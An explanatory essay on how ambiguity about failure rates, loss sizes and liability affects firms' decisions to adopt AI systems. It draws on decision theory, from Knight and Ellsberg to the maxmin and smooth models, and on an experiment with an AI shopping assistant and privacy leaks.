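# How Reducing Ambiguity About AI Risks Shapes Deployment and Adoption Decisions

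## How does ambiguity differ from risk?

In economics, risk means that people know the probabilities of the outcomes or can estimate them well, as with a fair die or the yearly number of house fires in a large city. Ambiguity, also called Knightian uncertainty, means that people do not know the probabilities, or know them only within a wide range. Many people prefer known odds to unknown ones even when they have no reason to think the unknown odds are worse. Economists call this preference ambiguity aversion and distinguish it from the ordinary dislike of risk.

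The distinction matters for artificial intelligence because the companies that build AI systems (developers) and the organisations that use them (adopters, such as a hospital or a bank) often cannot say how frequently a system will fail at a given task or what a failure would cost. An adopter that knew its tool would make one serious mistake in 10,000 cases could compare the expected loss with the savings. It might also find an insurer willing to cover the loss for a stated premium, which would make it a priced risk. An adopter that knows only that the rate is between one in 100 and one in a million cannot make that comparison and may decide not to use the tool. Testing, certification, insurance and limits on liability are possible ways to turn ambiguity into priced risk.

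The American economist Frank Knight was the first to distinguish the two. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. People can measure it if they can group similar cases and find out how the outcomes are distributed, either by calculation (dice) or from records (fires). A firm or an insurer can then pool the cases, which removes most of the uncertainty. They cannot do this when a situation is "in a high degree unique", and Knight's main example of such a situation was business judgement.

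*Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, a survey of the field by Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), points out that Knight's distinction depended on whether objective odds exist, and so on whether anyone can insure against the outcome. Knight thought that a person facing a single uncertain venture would still estimate a probability and act on it much as on known odds. On that view, unmeasurable uncertainty is a problem for insurers but changes individual decisions little. Later writers have often credited him with saying that people decide differently when the odds are unknown, but he did not quite make that psychological claim.

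### Ellsberg's two urns

Forty years later Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, found a simple choice in which people do not behave that way. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes two urns, each holding 100 balls that are either red or black. Urn II holds exactly 50 of each colour. In Urn I the number of red balls is undisclosed and could be anything from 0 to 100. The player bets on a colour, draws a ball, and wins 100 dollars if the colour matches and nothing otherwise.

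Most people do not care which colour they bet on within either urn. But when asked to choose between the urns, they pick Urn II whether the bet is on red or black.

No single probability can produce both answers. Let *p* be the player's probability of drawing red from Urn I. Preferring Urn II for the bet on red means that *p* is less than 1/2. The probability of drawing black from Urn I is 1 − *p*, so preferring Urn II for the bet on black means that 1 − *p* is less than 1/2, and *p* is therefore greater than 1/2. Dislike of risk cannot explain both answers either. Every bet pays 100 dollars or nothing, so someone who thinks in probabilities would always choose the bet more likely to win.

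These choices break the axioms that the statistician Leonard Savage proposed for rational decisions, under which people act as though they attached one definite probability to every event. When Ellsberg tried the problem on some of the leading theorists of the day, a few obeyed the axioms. Others, including Savage himself, saw the conflict, thought it over and kept their choices. A little evidence does not remove the preference. Ellsberg reported that people who had first seen two balls from Urn I, one of each colour, would pay somewhat more to bet on it, but still much less than they would pay to bet on Urn II.

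The decision theorist Howard Raiffa argued that this preference is a mistake. Applied to the two urns, his reasoning is that a player who tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to back in Urn I has exactly a one-half chance of winning, whatever the urn contains. Machina and Siniscalchi also report K. R. W. Brewer's 1963 reply that the coin only helps a player who is free to bet on either side. An adopter of AI lacks that freedom. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool gains if the tool works and loses if it fails, and it cannot toss a coin to decide whether to bet for or against the tool. Raiffa's argument therefore does not show that a cautious hospital is irrational.

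For Ellsberg, ambiguity depends on the amount, type and reliability of a person's information, and on how far the sources agree. Ambiguity can therefore be high even when information is plentiful, if people doubt that it is relevant or if experts contradict one another. AI is a good example, since a developer may publish scores on dozens of tests and still leave a hospital with little idea how the model will handle the hospital's patient notes.

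Whether people avoid ambiguity depends on the bet. In the experiments that Machina and Siniscalchi review, people tend to avoid ambiguity when a loss is unlikely. When a loss is likely, they often prefer the ambiguous option, apparently hoping that their chance of escaping the loss is better than it looks. Serious AI failures are mostly unlikely losses, for which experiments usually find ambiguity aversion.

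### Two decision rules

If people do not act on a single probability, economists need another account of what they do. Ellsberg suggested that they behave as if the worst outcomes were somewhat likelier than their own best estimates. Gilboa and Schmeidler gave the best-known formal version of that caution in 1989. Under their worst-case rule, which economists call maxmin expected utility, a person has a set *C* of probabilities that he or she considers credible. For each option the person works out the expected utility (the average value of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) under every member of the set, and judges the option by the lowest result. In symbols, the value of an option *f* is

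$$V(f)=\min_{\pi\in C}E_{\pi}[u(f)]$$

where *u* is the utility of an outcome, π is one of the credible probability distributions and $E_{\pi}$ is the average under it.

Suppose a player is sure that Urn I holds between 25 and 75 red balls, and count a win as 1 and a loss as 0. A bet on red from Urn I is then worth 0.25, because the worst credible case is 25 red balls. A bet on black is also worth 0.25, because the worst credible case for that bet is 75 red balls. Either bet on Urn II is worth 0.5, so the player prefers Urn II both times. These preferences no longer contradict each other, because the player judges each bet on Urn I by a different probability of drawing red.

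The trouble with this rule is that the set *C* does two jobs. A wide set might belong to someone who knows very little, or to someone who knows a fair amount and is extremely cautious, and an observer has no way to tell them apart. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, pulled the two apart. In the working-paper version, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002) describe a manager who asks several experts how likely a venture is to succeed, hears a different number from each, and has some view of how credible each expert is. The smooth model uses all of this. The manager works out the expected utility under each expert's probability, passes each result through a function φ, and then averages, using credibility as the weight:

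$$V(f)=E_{\mu}\big[\phi\big(E_{\pi}[u(f)]\big)\big]$$

μ stands for the credibility weights. The ambiguity the manager perceives depends on how much the experts disagree and how the weight is spread among them. The shape of φ describes how much the manager dislikes ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, the manager averages the experts' views and is neutral towards ambiguity. If φ is concave (bends downwards), a pessimistic expert lowers the value by more than an equally optimistic one raises it.

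Suppose the player in the urn example thinks Urn I is equally likely to hold 25 or 75 red balls, so that the average chance of red is 50%. If φ(*x*) = −e^(−α*x*)/α, a larger α means a stronger dislike of ambiguity. The player values the bet on red like a known chance of 46.9% when α is 1, 31.9% when α is 10, and 25.7% when α is 100. As α grows, this value approaches 25%, the worst-case answer, and Klibanoff and colleagues treat the worst-case rule as the limit of infinite ambiguity aversion.

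If the player's tastes stay the same, with α at 10, but an inspector establishes that the urn holds either 45 or 55 red balls, the value of the bet rises from 31.9% to 48.8%, even though the average chance is still 50%. Similarly, better information about an AI system can make it more attractive without making it any safer, which is the basic theoretical case for reducing ambiguity about AI.

The separation is cleaner in theory than in practice. Machina and Siniscalchi note that an observer who sees only ordinary choices cannot in general work out both μ and φ, so a refusal to adopt does not by itself show whether the firm lacks information or dislikes ambiguity. *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) later gave the smooth model a new foundation and studied the special case in which the person believes that data could reveal the true probabilities. That assumption seems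 fair for the failure rate of a fixed machine, but it is much less plausible for a system that keeps changing.

### What can be ambiguous about an AI system

A hospital that uses a language model to summarise patient records may not know how often a summary will leave out something important, such as an allergy. It also may not know how large the loss would be, since a nurse might catch the omission in time or a patient might die. And it may not know who will have to pay, because the hospital, the doctor, the software vendor, the developer of the underlying model and their insurers could all owe a share.

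Most of the theory concerns ambiguity about the failure rate, which experimenters can vary directly. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, for example, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) told some users of an AI shopping assistant that the chance of a data leak was 30%, and told others only that it was between 10% and 50%. People also dislike ambiguity about amounts. Among the studies that Machina and Siniscalchi survey, Eliaz and Ortoleva found ambiguity aversion when the odds were fixed and the size of the prize was unclear, and Du and Budescu found that people would pay more to narrow a range of outcomes than a range of probabilities. There is less evidence on ambiguity about who pays for a loss. In an experiment with real losses, Koch and Schunk found stronger ambiguity aversion under unlimited liability than under limited liability, which at least suggests that liability rules affect how people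 respond to unknown odds.

The adopter's expected cost is the product of these unknowns, so their ranges multiply. Suppose a failure occurs in between one in 1,000 and one in 100 cases, causes a loss of $100,000 to $1 million, and leaves the adopter to pay between a fifth of the loss and all of it. The expected cost per case is then between $20 and $10,000, a 500-fold range. A perfect test of the failure rate would still leave a 50-fold range, because it would not measure the size of the loss or the adopter's share.

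When general-purpose models change every few months, it is hard to know how often they will fail, how large the losses will be and who will pay for them. Failure rates are estimated from records of similar cases, but nobody can be sure that an old version's errors are a guide to a new version's. Even one version has no single failure rate, because the same model may draft marketing emails in one office and check drug doses in another. The size of the loss also depends on the task, and it can jump when an update lets a model take actions that it could previously only recommend. Courts decide who pays slowly and case by case, and by the time they rule, the model, the contract and the product built on the model may all have been replaced.

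Measurement is still possible. Knight allowed that even true uncertainties show some regularity when people group them by almost any common feature. A bank that logs 50,000 uses of one model on one narrow task has a reasonably good group of cases to measure, but it cannot know in advance how much of that record will still apply after the next update.

### How insurance pools losses

Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance a year of losing $100,000, and their losses are independent. Each firm faces either no loss or a very painful one, but the group can expect about 100 losses a year, and in most years the number will fall between 80 and 120. An insurer that collects $1,000 a year from each firm, plus a margin for expenses and bad years, can be somewhat confident of paying every claim.

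Buyers' behaviour can throw off these calculations. Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else bears the loss, as when an insured hospital stops double-checking its AI summaries. Insurers commonly respond by making the customer bear part of every loss. Adverse selection means that those with the worst risks tend to be the keenest to buy. If careful firms expect to lose 500 dollars a year and careless ones 1,500, a flat premium of 1,000 dollars is a good deal only for the careless ones. As careful firms drop out, the insurer has to raise the premium towards 1,500.

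Correlated losses hit many policyholders at once because they share a cause. Suppose all 10,000 firms rely on the same AI model, and the 1% is the chance that a defect in it hits them all in the same year. The average yearly loss is still 10 million dollars. But in 99 years out of 100 the insurer pays nothing, and in the remaining year it owes a billion dollars while collecting little more than 10 million in premiums. Adding more customers who use the same model only increases the loss in that year.

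Ambiguity about the failure rate causes a similar problem even when failures are independent. If the true chance of failure could be anything from 0.5% to 5%, expected claims lie between $5 million and $50 million, and an insurer that misjudges the rate misprices every policy. Pooling evens out random variation in claims, but it doesn't reveal the underlying rate. The people who set premiums seem to dislike this ambiguity as much as their customers do. The studies that Machina and Siniscalchi collect found ambiguity aversion among professional actuaries and experienced underwriters as well.

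## Why would unknown odds keep a firm out altogether?

An investor who dislikes risk normally buys less of a risky asset or insists on a lower price. Ambiguity can keep the investor out of the market altogether, even at prices that look attractive on the best estimate. Economists call this non-participation. Dow and Werlang (1992) derived it in *Uncertainty Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Optimal Choice of Portfolio* for an investor choosing between a safe asset and an uncertain one.

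Suppose an asset pays $100 with a probability somewhere between 40% and 60%, and otherwise pays nothing. An investor who follows the worst-case rule and cares only about average payoffs will buy it only below $40, because the worst credible probability for a buyer is 40%. The investor could also sell the asset short, which means selling a borrowed asset and later paying the lender whatever it pays out. A short seller loses when the asset pays out, so the worst credible probability is now 60%, and the investor sells only above $60. At any price between $40 and $60, the investor does nothing. At $50, for instance, the average loss in the worst case is $10 whether the investor buys or sells.

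An investor who was sure that the probability was 50% would buy below $50, sell above it, and do neither only at $50. An ambiguity-averse investor would do neither over a range of prices, which widens as the aversion increases. Dow and Werlang had already drawn this contrast in a 1988 working paper. Their theory differs slightly from the worst-case rule and allows the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to less than one. In this example, the investor would give 40% to the asset paying and 40% to its not paying, and the missing 20% would measure the ambiguity.

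Dislike of risk alone does not have this effect. Epstein and Schneider (2010), in *Ambiguity and Asset Markets*, compare the two using an investor who divides wealth between a safe asset and an uncertain one. Let μ be the best estimate of the extra return on the uncertain asset, σ² its variance, and *e* the margin by which μ could be wrong in either direction. The share of wealth that a worst-case investor puts into the uncertain asset is

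$$\theta=\begin{cases}(\mu-e)/\sigma^2 & \text{if } \mu>e\\ 0 & \text{if } -e\le\mu\le e\end{cases}$$

(If μ is below −*e*, the investor sells short.) If the extra return is 4% and the variance is 0.04 (a standard deviation of 20%), an investor who faces no ambiguity puts everything into the uncertain asset. Each doubling of the variance halves the holding, so no amount of risk brings it to zero. A margin *e* of two percentage points also halves the holding, but a margin of four points or more eliminates it.

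The penalty for risk grows with the square of the holding, so a small enough holding carries very little risk compared with its expected gain. But the penalty for ambiguity grows in proportion to the holding, as the expected gain does, so buying less doesn't help. Small improvements in the best estimate don't help either. If the margin is five points, an investor whose best estimate rises from 1% to 4% still buys nothing.

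Epstein and Schneider point out that the smooth model, in which people weigh different possible probabilities instead of looking only at the worst, does not normally lead investors to stay out of a market altogether. Such an investor buys at least a little of any asset that looks favourable on average. So whether ambiguity keeps investors out depends on how they handle it, at least for assets they can buy in small amounts.

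### What happens to prices when some people stay out

In a real market, some people know more than others. *Ambiguity and Nonparticipation* (Easley and O'Hara, 2009) models a market in which some traders face ambiguity and rationally choose to avoid it, and examines how their avoidance affects the risk premium (the extra return people demand for holding a risky asset).

Ogawa and Sakamoto (2021), in *Welfare Implications of Mitigating Investment Uncertainty*, set out a version of the model that is easy to illustrate with numbers. Suppose everyone starts with one share, the average payoff of a share is $100, and a person who knows the odds wants a discount of $10 to hold one share or $20 per share to hold two. If everyone knows the odds, each person keeps one share and the price is $90. Now suppose half of them know only that the average payoff is between $75 and $125. They sell their shares,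 the informed half must hold two each, and the price falls to $80. That is still above $75, so the uninformed half stay out. The risk premium has doubled from $10 to $20, although the shares are no riskier than before. An economist who assumed that everyone knew the odds would find the premium puzzlingly large.

Suppose next that a regulator rules out the worst cases, so the uninformed half can be sure the average payoff is at least $90. They now buy half a share each, the price rises to $85 and the premium falls to $15, even though the true odds have not changed.

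This is why Easley and O'Hara recommend regulating unlikely events in particular. Ruling out a very rare disaster barely changes the average payoff, so informed traders hardly notice it, but it can matter a lot to traders who focus on the worst case. Ogawa and Sakamoto give the example of a government guarantee, which raises the lowest average payoff that investors need to consider.

Easley and O'Hara expect such regulation to increase welfare. Ogawa and Sakamoto also find that total welfare rises, but that informed traders lose because they can no longer buy so cheaply. In the example above, each newcomer gains the equivalent of $6.25 and each informed trader loses $3.75. The newcomers could pay the informed traders enough to leave everyone better off. Sellers may gain too. Easley and O'Hara (2010), in *Microstructure and Ambiguity*, argue that a stock exchange designed to reduce ambiguity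 lets companies raise capital more cheaply. A developer selling to wary hospitals has a similar interest in reassuring them.

### A hospital and a diagnostic tool

Buying an AI system differs from buying shares in two ways. A hospital cannot sell a diagnostic tool short, so it only needs to worry about the tool being worse than expected. It also usually has to either adopt the tool or go without it, with little in between.

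Suppose a hospital would gain $1 million a year from a diagnostic AI, but a serious failure would cost it $20 million. Its best estimate of the yearly chance of such a failure, *p*, is 2%, but it considers anything from 0.5% to 8% credible. The expected yearly result in millions of dollars is 1 − 20*p*. At 2%, the hospital expects to gain $0.6 million a year. At 8%, it expects to lose $0.6 million, so under the worst-case rule it stays out.

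| Credible chance of failure per year | Expected result at the best estimate | Expected result in the worst credible case | Decision under the worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 8% (best estimate 2%) | +$0.6m | −$0.6m | Stay out |
| 1% to 4% (best estimate 2%) | +$0.6m | +$0.2m | Adopt |
| 6% to 7% (best estimate 6.5%) | −$0.3m | −$0.4m | Stay out |

If tests narrow the range to between 1% and 4%, the hospital adopts the tool, even though its best estimate is still 2%. The tool breaks even at a 5% chance of failure, so the hospital needs an upper bound below 5%. The lower bound makes no difference, so proof that the tool sometimes performs superbly would not persuade the hospital. Insurance or a liability cap could also lead the hospital to adopt the tool, by reducing its losses from a failure.

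Tests could instead show that the chance of failure is between 6% and 7%. The hospital then knows the odds better than in either of the other cases, and it has good reason to stay out because the tool loses money across that whole range. Less ambiguity therefore does not guarantee more adoption, and a test is still useful when it leads a hospital to reject a bad tool.

The hospital can also stay out under the smooth model, because it must either adopt the tool fully or not at all. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that the tool is good (a 0.5% chance of failure a year) and a 20% chance that it is bad (an 8% chance), so the average chance of failure is again 2%. With the formula for φ from the urn example, and results measured in millions of dollars, the hospital adopts the tool only if α is below about 2.5.

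The two models disagree about pilots. Suppose the hospital could try the tool on a tenth of its patients, for a tenth of the gain and a tenth of the chance of failure. A smooth-model hospital with α at 3 would refuse full adoption but would value the pilot at about $54,000 a year. A worst-case hospital would expect to lose $60,000 on the pilot and would refuse that as well. An organisation that turns down full adoption but is happy to run small trials is therefore probably not following the worst-case rule in its pure form. (It may also be running the trial in order to learn, which gives it a further reason to start small.)

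### Waiting

So far the hospital has had to choose between adopting now and never adopting, but most firms can also wait. In *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty* (2002; published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2007), Nishimura and Ozaki studied how ambiguity affects when a firm makes an investment it cannot undo. Their example is a firm that owns a patent and must build a factory to use it.

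Suppose the factory costs $100 million and, if the firm builds it now, earns $30 million this year. Next year it will earn $150 million in a boom or $50 million in a slump, with equal probability. Ignoring interest, building now is worth $30 million, which is this year's $30 million plus an average of $100 million next year, minus the $100 million cost. If the firm waits, it will build only in a boom and make $50 million. A boom has a 50% chance, so waiting is worth $25 million, which is less than building now, and the firm builds now.

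If the future becomes riskier, with $170 million in a boom and $30 million in a slump, building now is still worth $30 million. But waiting is worth $35 million, because the firm would collect the larger boom profit and avoid the slump. The firm therefore waits, and its patent becomes more valuable.

Now suppose the profits are the original ones but the odds are ambiguous, with the chance of a boom somewhere between 25% and 75%. Under the worst-case rule, building now is worth $5 million and waiting is worth $12.5 million. The firm waits again, but this time the patent has lost more than half its value. Ambiguity reduces the value of both choices, but it reduces the value of building now by more, because waiting lets the firm avoid the slump.

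Risk and ambiguity can both lead a hospital to postpone buying an AI tool, so an outsider cannot tell from the delay alone which is responsible. An outsider could learn more from how much the hospital would pay for an option to buy the tool next year, because that amount rises with risk and falls with ambiguity.

Ambiguity can also make people act sooner. Miao and Wang (2011), in *Risk, uncertainty, and option exercise*, showed that the effect depends on whether the ambiguity is mainly about what happens if one waits or about what happens after one acts. In an example from their 2004 draft, an investor can pay 145 for a project whose value rises or falls by half each period. The investor is very impatient and counts money received one period later at a fifth of its value. If the project is now worth 150, buying it yields 5. If its value rises to 225 next period, buying it then would yield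 80. When the chance of a rise is one-half, waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.2 × 80 = 8 today, so the investor waits. But if the chance of a rise could be as low as one-quarter, waiting is worth only 4 in the worst case, and the investor buys now.

In that example, buying ends all the uncertainty, so ambiguity reduces only the value of waiting. Miao and Wang also analyzed a project that keeps earning uncertain profits for years after the investment. In that case, ambiguity reduces the value of investing even more than the value of waiting, so the investor delays. Most AI adoption resembles the second case. A hospital that installs the tool faces the same unknown chance of failure every year, so ambiguity will usually make it wait. It might hurry if a vendor offered to bear all the losses at a fixed price and nobody knew whether the offer would still be open next year.

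### Learning

Waiting is most useful if the firm learns something in the meantime. Suppose a perfect test could show whether the hospital's tool is good (0.5%) or bad (8%). A hospital that is sure the chance of a bad tool is 20%, and has no aversion to ambiguity, would adopt the tool untested and expect to gain $0.6 million from a single year's use. With the test, it would adopt only a good tool and expect to gain 0.8 × $0.9 million, or $0.72 million. It would therefore pay up to $120,000 for the test.

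A hospital that judges each choice by its worst case, and puts the chance that the tool is bad between 10% and 40%, would pay more for the test, up to $240,000. But it would pay nothing if that range reached 100%. In the worst case, the test would then only confirm that the tool is bad, and the hospital would lose the fee and stay out, as it would have without the test.

*Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency* (2017) reports the same pattern in a more general setting, in which a person can pay to keep sampling before choosing a bet. People facing more ambiguity sample for longer, up to a point beyond which they refuse to sample at all. The organisations with the widest ranges of possible odds may therefore be the least willing to pay to narrow them, so a vendor, an insurer or a public body may have to pay for the tests instead.

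Ambiguity may persist even as experience accumulates, and Epstein and Schneider use a thought experiment to explain why. Imagine a long row of urns. Someone tosses a fair coin once to decide whether every urn gets one black ball or one white ball. Each urn also gets either two or six extra balls, half of them black and half white, and this number changes from urn to urn in a way that nobody understands. You draw a black ball from the first urn. This draw is ambiguous evidence about the coin toss, because the chance that the ball chosen by the coin is black is now 2/3 if the urn had two extra balls, but only 4/7 if it had six.

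Even someone who was certain that the coin ball was black would know only that the chance of drawing black from the next urn is between 4/7 and 2/3. No number of draws from earlier urns would narrow that range. Successive versions of an AI model may be like these urns, with some features in common and others that change unpredictably at each update.

### Objections

The hospital example treats the cost of staying out as known. In practice the alternative is a doctor, and nobody counts all the diagnoses that doctors miss. Suppose the tool's whole $1 million benefit comes from preventing doctors' errors, and that those errors could cost from $0.5 million to $2 million a year. Without the tool, the hospital's worst credible loss is $2 million. With the tool, it is 8% of $20 million, or $1.6 million. A hospital that decides by the worst case should now adopt the tool, even though the tool's range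 of 0.5% to 8% is as wide as before. Miao and Wang similarly found that a firm deciding whether to close down leaves sooner if the ambiguity is about its present business and later if the ambiguity is about what it would do instead.

The usual reply is that hospitals understand human error much better than AI error. They have years of incident reports and legal claims, and insurers already sell malpractice cover for doctors at a stated premium. If this evidence showed that doctors' errors cost at most $1.5 million a year, the hospital that decides by the worst case would again stay out. The reply seems right for errors that lead to complaints, but much weaker for errors that nobody notices. The argument for staying out therefore applies best to organisations that know their current failure rates, or believe they do.

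If rival hospitals adopt the tool and attract patients away, a hospital that stays out loses *C* million dollars a year. It now adopts whenever the upper bound on the chance of failure is below (1 + *C*)/20. A loss of $0.2 million therefore raises the threshold from 5% to 6%, and a loss of more than $0.6 million would lead even a hospital whose range goes up to 8% to adopt. The effect is even stronger when the competitive loss is unknown, because a hospital that plans for the worst case assumes the highest credible loss.

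Rivals can also give a hospital reasons to wait. Their experience may reveal the tool's failure rate at no cost to the hospital, and if they pass their savings on in lower prices, the hospital gains less by joining them. Pressure from rivals also doesn't show that the tool is worth its cost. A large enough *C* would lead the hospital to adopt the tool even when the chance of failure is known to be between 6% and 7%. That might be the right decision for the hospital, but failures would still cost more than the $1 million the tool brings in, and patients could bear some of that cost.

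It is also odd to attribute a preference to a hospital, which is a group of people with different opinions and incentives. Shareholders of a private hospital chain, for example, own many other assets, but diversification may not lead them to ignore an uncertainty that affects only one. Epstein and Schneider show that an investor who is equally unsure about many separate assets can average out the risk by spreading money among them, but still judges every asset at its worst. Diversification reduces the ambiguity only if the investor believes that the assets cannot all be at their worst together.

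The actuarial dissertation *Ambiguity Aversion and Insurance* argues that financial institutions as a whole can be modelled as ambiguity-averse. An organisation's procedures can have this effect even if nobody in it dislikes ambiguity. Suppose a hospital's head of radiology puts the yearly chance of a tool failing at 0.5%, the finance director at 2% and the lawyer at 8%. Each simply compares the expected gain with the expected loss, and only the lawyer concludes that the tool isn't worth buying. If any of the three can veto the purchase, the hospital behaves as it would under the worst-case rule. If they decide by majority vote, it buys the tool. A real organisation's decision may therefore depend more on who has to sign the contract than on its attitude to ambiguity.

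The oldest dispute is about whether ambiguity aversion is rational. Some critics say that the worst-case rule amounts to paranoia. Epstein and Schneider reply that the rule does not require people to consider every logically possible probability. The hospital, for example, considers probabilities only up to 8% because it finds higher figures not credible, though they are logically possible. Epstein and Schneider also argue that it would be irrational for a person with poor information to act as though it were good.

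A more serious criticism is that ambiguity-averse people can fail to carry out their own plans. Ellsberg's 1961 paper also describes an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Suppose a player backs either red or black, and wins if the ball drawn is that color or yellow. Backing black gives a known two-thirds chance of winning, while backing red might give only one-third, so a worst-case player plans to back black. The player is then told that the ball is not yellow. The chance that it is red is now at least one-third, but the chance that it is black could be zero, so the player switches to red. A player who foresaw this would pay not to be told, which is hard to defend.

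Epstein and Schneider favour a model that avoids such reversals. A person in this model has a set of credible probabilities for each next step and works backwards from the end, so a plan that is best today will still be best tomorrow. Miao and Wang also use this approach, and note that it restricts the beliefs a person may hold about the whole sequence of events. Critics can fairly say that the restriction is there to rescue the theory, but the model at least shows that people can be cautious about unknown odds without contradicting themselves.

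Whether firms are averse to ambiguity matters more for adoption than whether they should be. A hospital that acted on its best estimate of 2% would already buy the tool, and narrowing the range to between 1% and 4% would not change its decision. But if a hospital stays out because of the 8%, better information can bring it in, whether its caution is wise or mistaken. If the caution is mistaken, the case for better information is, if anything, stronger, because the hospital has been giving up an expected $0.6 million a year.

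## Do people avoid technologies whose odds are unknown?

In theory, unknown odds can keep an ambiguity-averse person out of a market altogether. It is harder to show that people avoid real technologies for this reason, because someone who turns down an AI tool may dislike risk, distrust the company or have no use for the tool. An experiment can separate ambiguity aversion from these other motives by offering the same tool with known odds to some people and with unknown odds to others.

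### A test with an AI shopping assistant

Erlei and colleagues tested this online with 610 people. Participants chose between a standard basket of products worth 20 coins and a basket picked by an AI assistant worth 35 coins. Fifty coins were worth a dollar. To use the assistant, they had to give it personal data, which might leak to a seller's pricing algorithm later in the experiment. A leak raised the seller's price by 30 coins.

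The researchers told 308 participants that the chance of a leak was 30%, and told the other 302 only that it was between 10% and 50%. They also had some participants share their gender, age and income range, and others share their answers to questions about risk, patience and generosity. A neutral version put the same money at stake without the threat of a leak. Participants still shared their gender, age and income range, but a lottery with the same odds decided whether they paid a 30-coin surcharge.

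With a 30% chance of losing 30 coins, the assistant was worth 26 coins on average, compared with 20 for the standard basket. With a 50% chance, it was still worth 20, so someone who cared only about average winnings had no reason to refuse it in either case.

| What could go wrong | Share using the assistant, known 30% chance | Share using the assistant, chance between 10% and 50% |
|---|---|---|
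| Random surcharge (neutral) | 53% | 56% |
| Leak of preference data | 50% | 42% |
| Leak of gender, age and income | 52% | 34% |

(Erlei and colleagues give the known-odds shares only as around 50%. The figures here follow from their regression results.)

Adoption fell only when people faced a possible privacy leak and did not know how likely it was. Ambiguity alone did not lower adoption, since slightly more people in the neutral version used the assistant when the odds were unknown, a difference well within chance. Nor did the privacy threat alone, as about half the participants in both versions used the assistant when the risk was known to be 30%.

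The evidence is stronger for demographic data than for preference data. Erlei and colleagues compare each leak with the neutral version under unknown odds, and both differences are statistically significant, though the one for preference data only barely (p = 0.048). Measuring the effect of ambiguity also requires comparing across the rows of the table. For demographic data, adoption drops from 52% to 34%, which is very unlikely to be chance. For preference data, it drops from 50% to 42%, and with groups of about 100 people, chance alone would produce a gap that size roughly one time in four.

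The neutral result is hard to reconcile with the worst-case rule. A participant who followed that rule would assume a 50% chance of the surcharge and value the assistant at 20 coins, no more than the standard basket. Anyone who disliked risk even slightly would then reject the assistant. Many participants evidently did dislike risk, because nearly half turned down a favourable bet when the odds were known, yet no more of them declined when the odds were unknown.

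One possible reason is that each participant saw only one version. Fox and Tversky showed in 1995 that people mark down an ambiguous bet much more when they see it next to a bet with known odds than when they judge it by itself. Ellsberg's players could compare both urns. A hospital that weighs an AI tool against a procedure it has used for years makes a similar comparison, so the neutral result may understate the hospital's reaction.

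To explain why ambiguity would matter only for leaks, Erlei and colleagues suggest that people who don't know the odds tend to assume bad ones, and that a leak also feels like a betrayal. At a known 30% risk, the assistant beats the standard basket by 6 coins, so a participant has to dislike the leak by at least that much to refuse. If a participant facing the wide range assumes 40%, the margin shrinks to 3 coins, and at 50% the slightest dislike is enough. In a questionnaire afterwards, people in the leak groups reported stronger feelings of betrayal than people in the neutral groups, by about one point on a five-point scale.

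This explanation is plausible but incomplete. People in the neutral version who assumed bad odds and disliked risk should also have become more reluctant. Perhaps people are more pessimistic about leaks than about lotteries. If so, ambiguity about an AI system would deter people most where a failure feels like a breach of trust, and much less where it only costs money.

### What people paid to be safe

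Participants could also bid up to 30 coins for a "privacy label" that guaranteed no leak in a second round. In the neutral version, they bid to escape the surcharge lottery. The computer then drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the label at that price. Under this procedure, people do best by bidding exactly what the label is worth to them.

Nobody should have bid more than 15 coins, because the assistant's basket was worth only 15 more than the standard one. People who had refused the assistant bid 13.6 coins on average, while those who had used it bid 17.7. Theory predicts the reverse order, since people who had already accepted the danger of a leak should have had less to gain from removing it.

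The label in Erlei and colleagues' experiment removed the leak itself as well as the doubt about how likely it was. The bids for it therefore show that people wanted protection, but they are weaker evidence for the paper's conclusion that people are willing to pay for transparency. Users bid 17.3 coins when they knew the odds and 18.3 when they did not, and non-users bid 13.2 and 14.0, so ambiguity added about one coin, or two cents. A label that stated the true probability but left the danger in place would have better tested what people will pay for information.

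The average bid was also close to 15 coins, the middle of the permitted range, which is roughly what random bidding would produce. Participants trusted the label completely, so their bids are probably an upper limit on what a real certificate could be worth.

In the second round, the privacy threat no longer reduced adoption. People whose data had leaked in the first round were more likely to use the assistant again, but only people who had used it could suffer a leak, so the difference partly reflects who liked it to begin with. The first-round hesitation did not last long, which is a reason to be careful about predicting years of non-participation from a single choice.

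### When people prefer not to know

Erlei and colleagues cite two examples of contrary results from earlier privacy research, both of which are less contrary than they first appear.

Sachs and Schnurr (2021) gave 172 students a logic test and then threatened to disclose their results to others. Each student chose between two bags of coloured chips, one with a known mixture and one with an unknown mixture, and an unlucky draw could lead to disclosure. The chance of an unlucky draw was about one-half when the bags had two colours and about one-tenth when they had ten. The researchers varied the odds in the known bag to find the odds at which each student considered the two bags equally good.

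Students who wanted to keep their results private preferred known odds when disclosure was unlikely, but unknown odds when it was likely. Other students, who seemed to welcome disclosure, had no clear preference when it was unlikely and preferred known odds when it was likely. *Privacy Risks in Digital Markets* (Sachs and Schnurr, 2022) reports the same reversal for losses, where most people avoid ambiguity when the loss is unlikely but a significant share seek it when the loss is likely. So people do sometimes prefer unknown odds, but mainly when they already expect a bad outcome.

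The other example is a survey of 119 people, most of them students or young workers. In *Uncertainty, Ambiguity and Privacy*, Acquisti and Grossklags (2005) first asked how much respondents would want to be paid for 13 kinds of personal information if they could not know or control how a marketing company would use it. Many refused at any price. For the rights to their future health history, 78 out of 118 answered "never" and only seven would have taken $500 or less. The researchers then asked what discount on a $500 purchase people would accept for the same information. For ten of the 13 kinds of data, more people agreed to a deal, and those who named a price both times often asked for less.

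Respondents accepted a modest, certain discount in return for consequences they could not foresee, which Acquisti and Grossklags argue contradicts the general belief that people avoid ambiguity. But the consequences were just as unclear in the first question. The wording had changed to describe a purchase and mention a figure of $500. The survey shows that a familiar setting can make people stop worrying about unknown odds, but not how they would have answered if they had known the odds.

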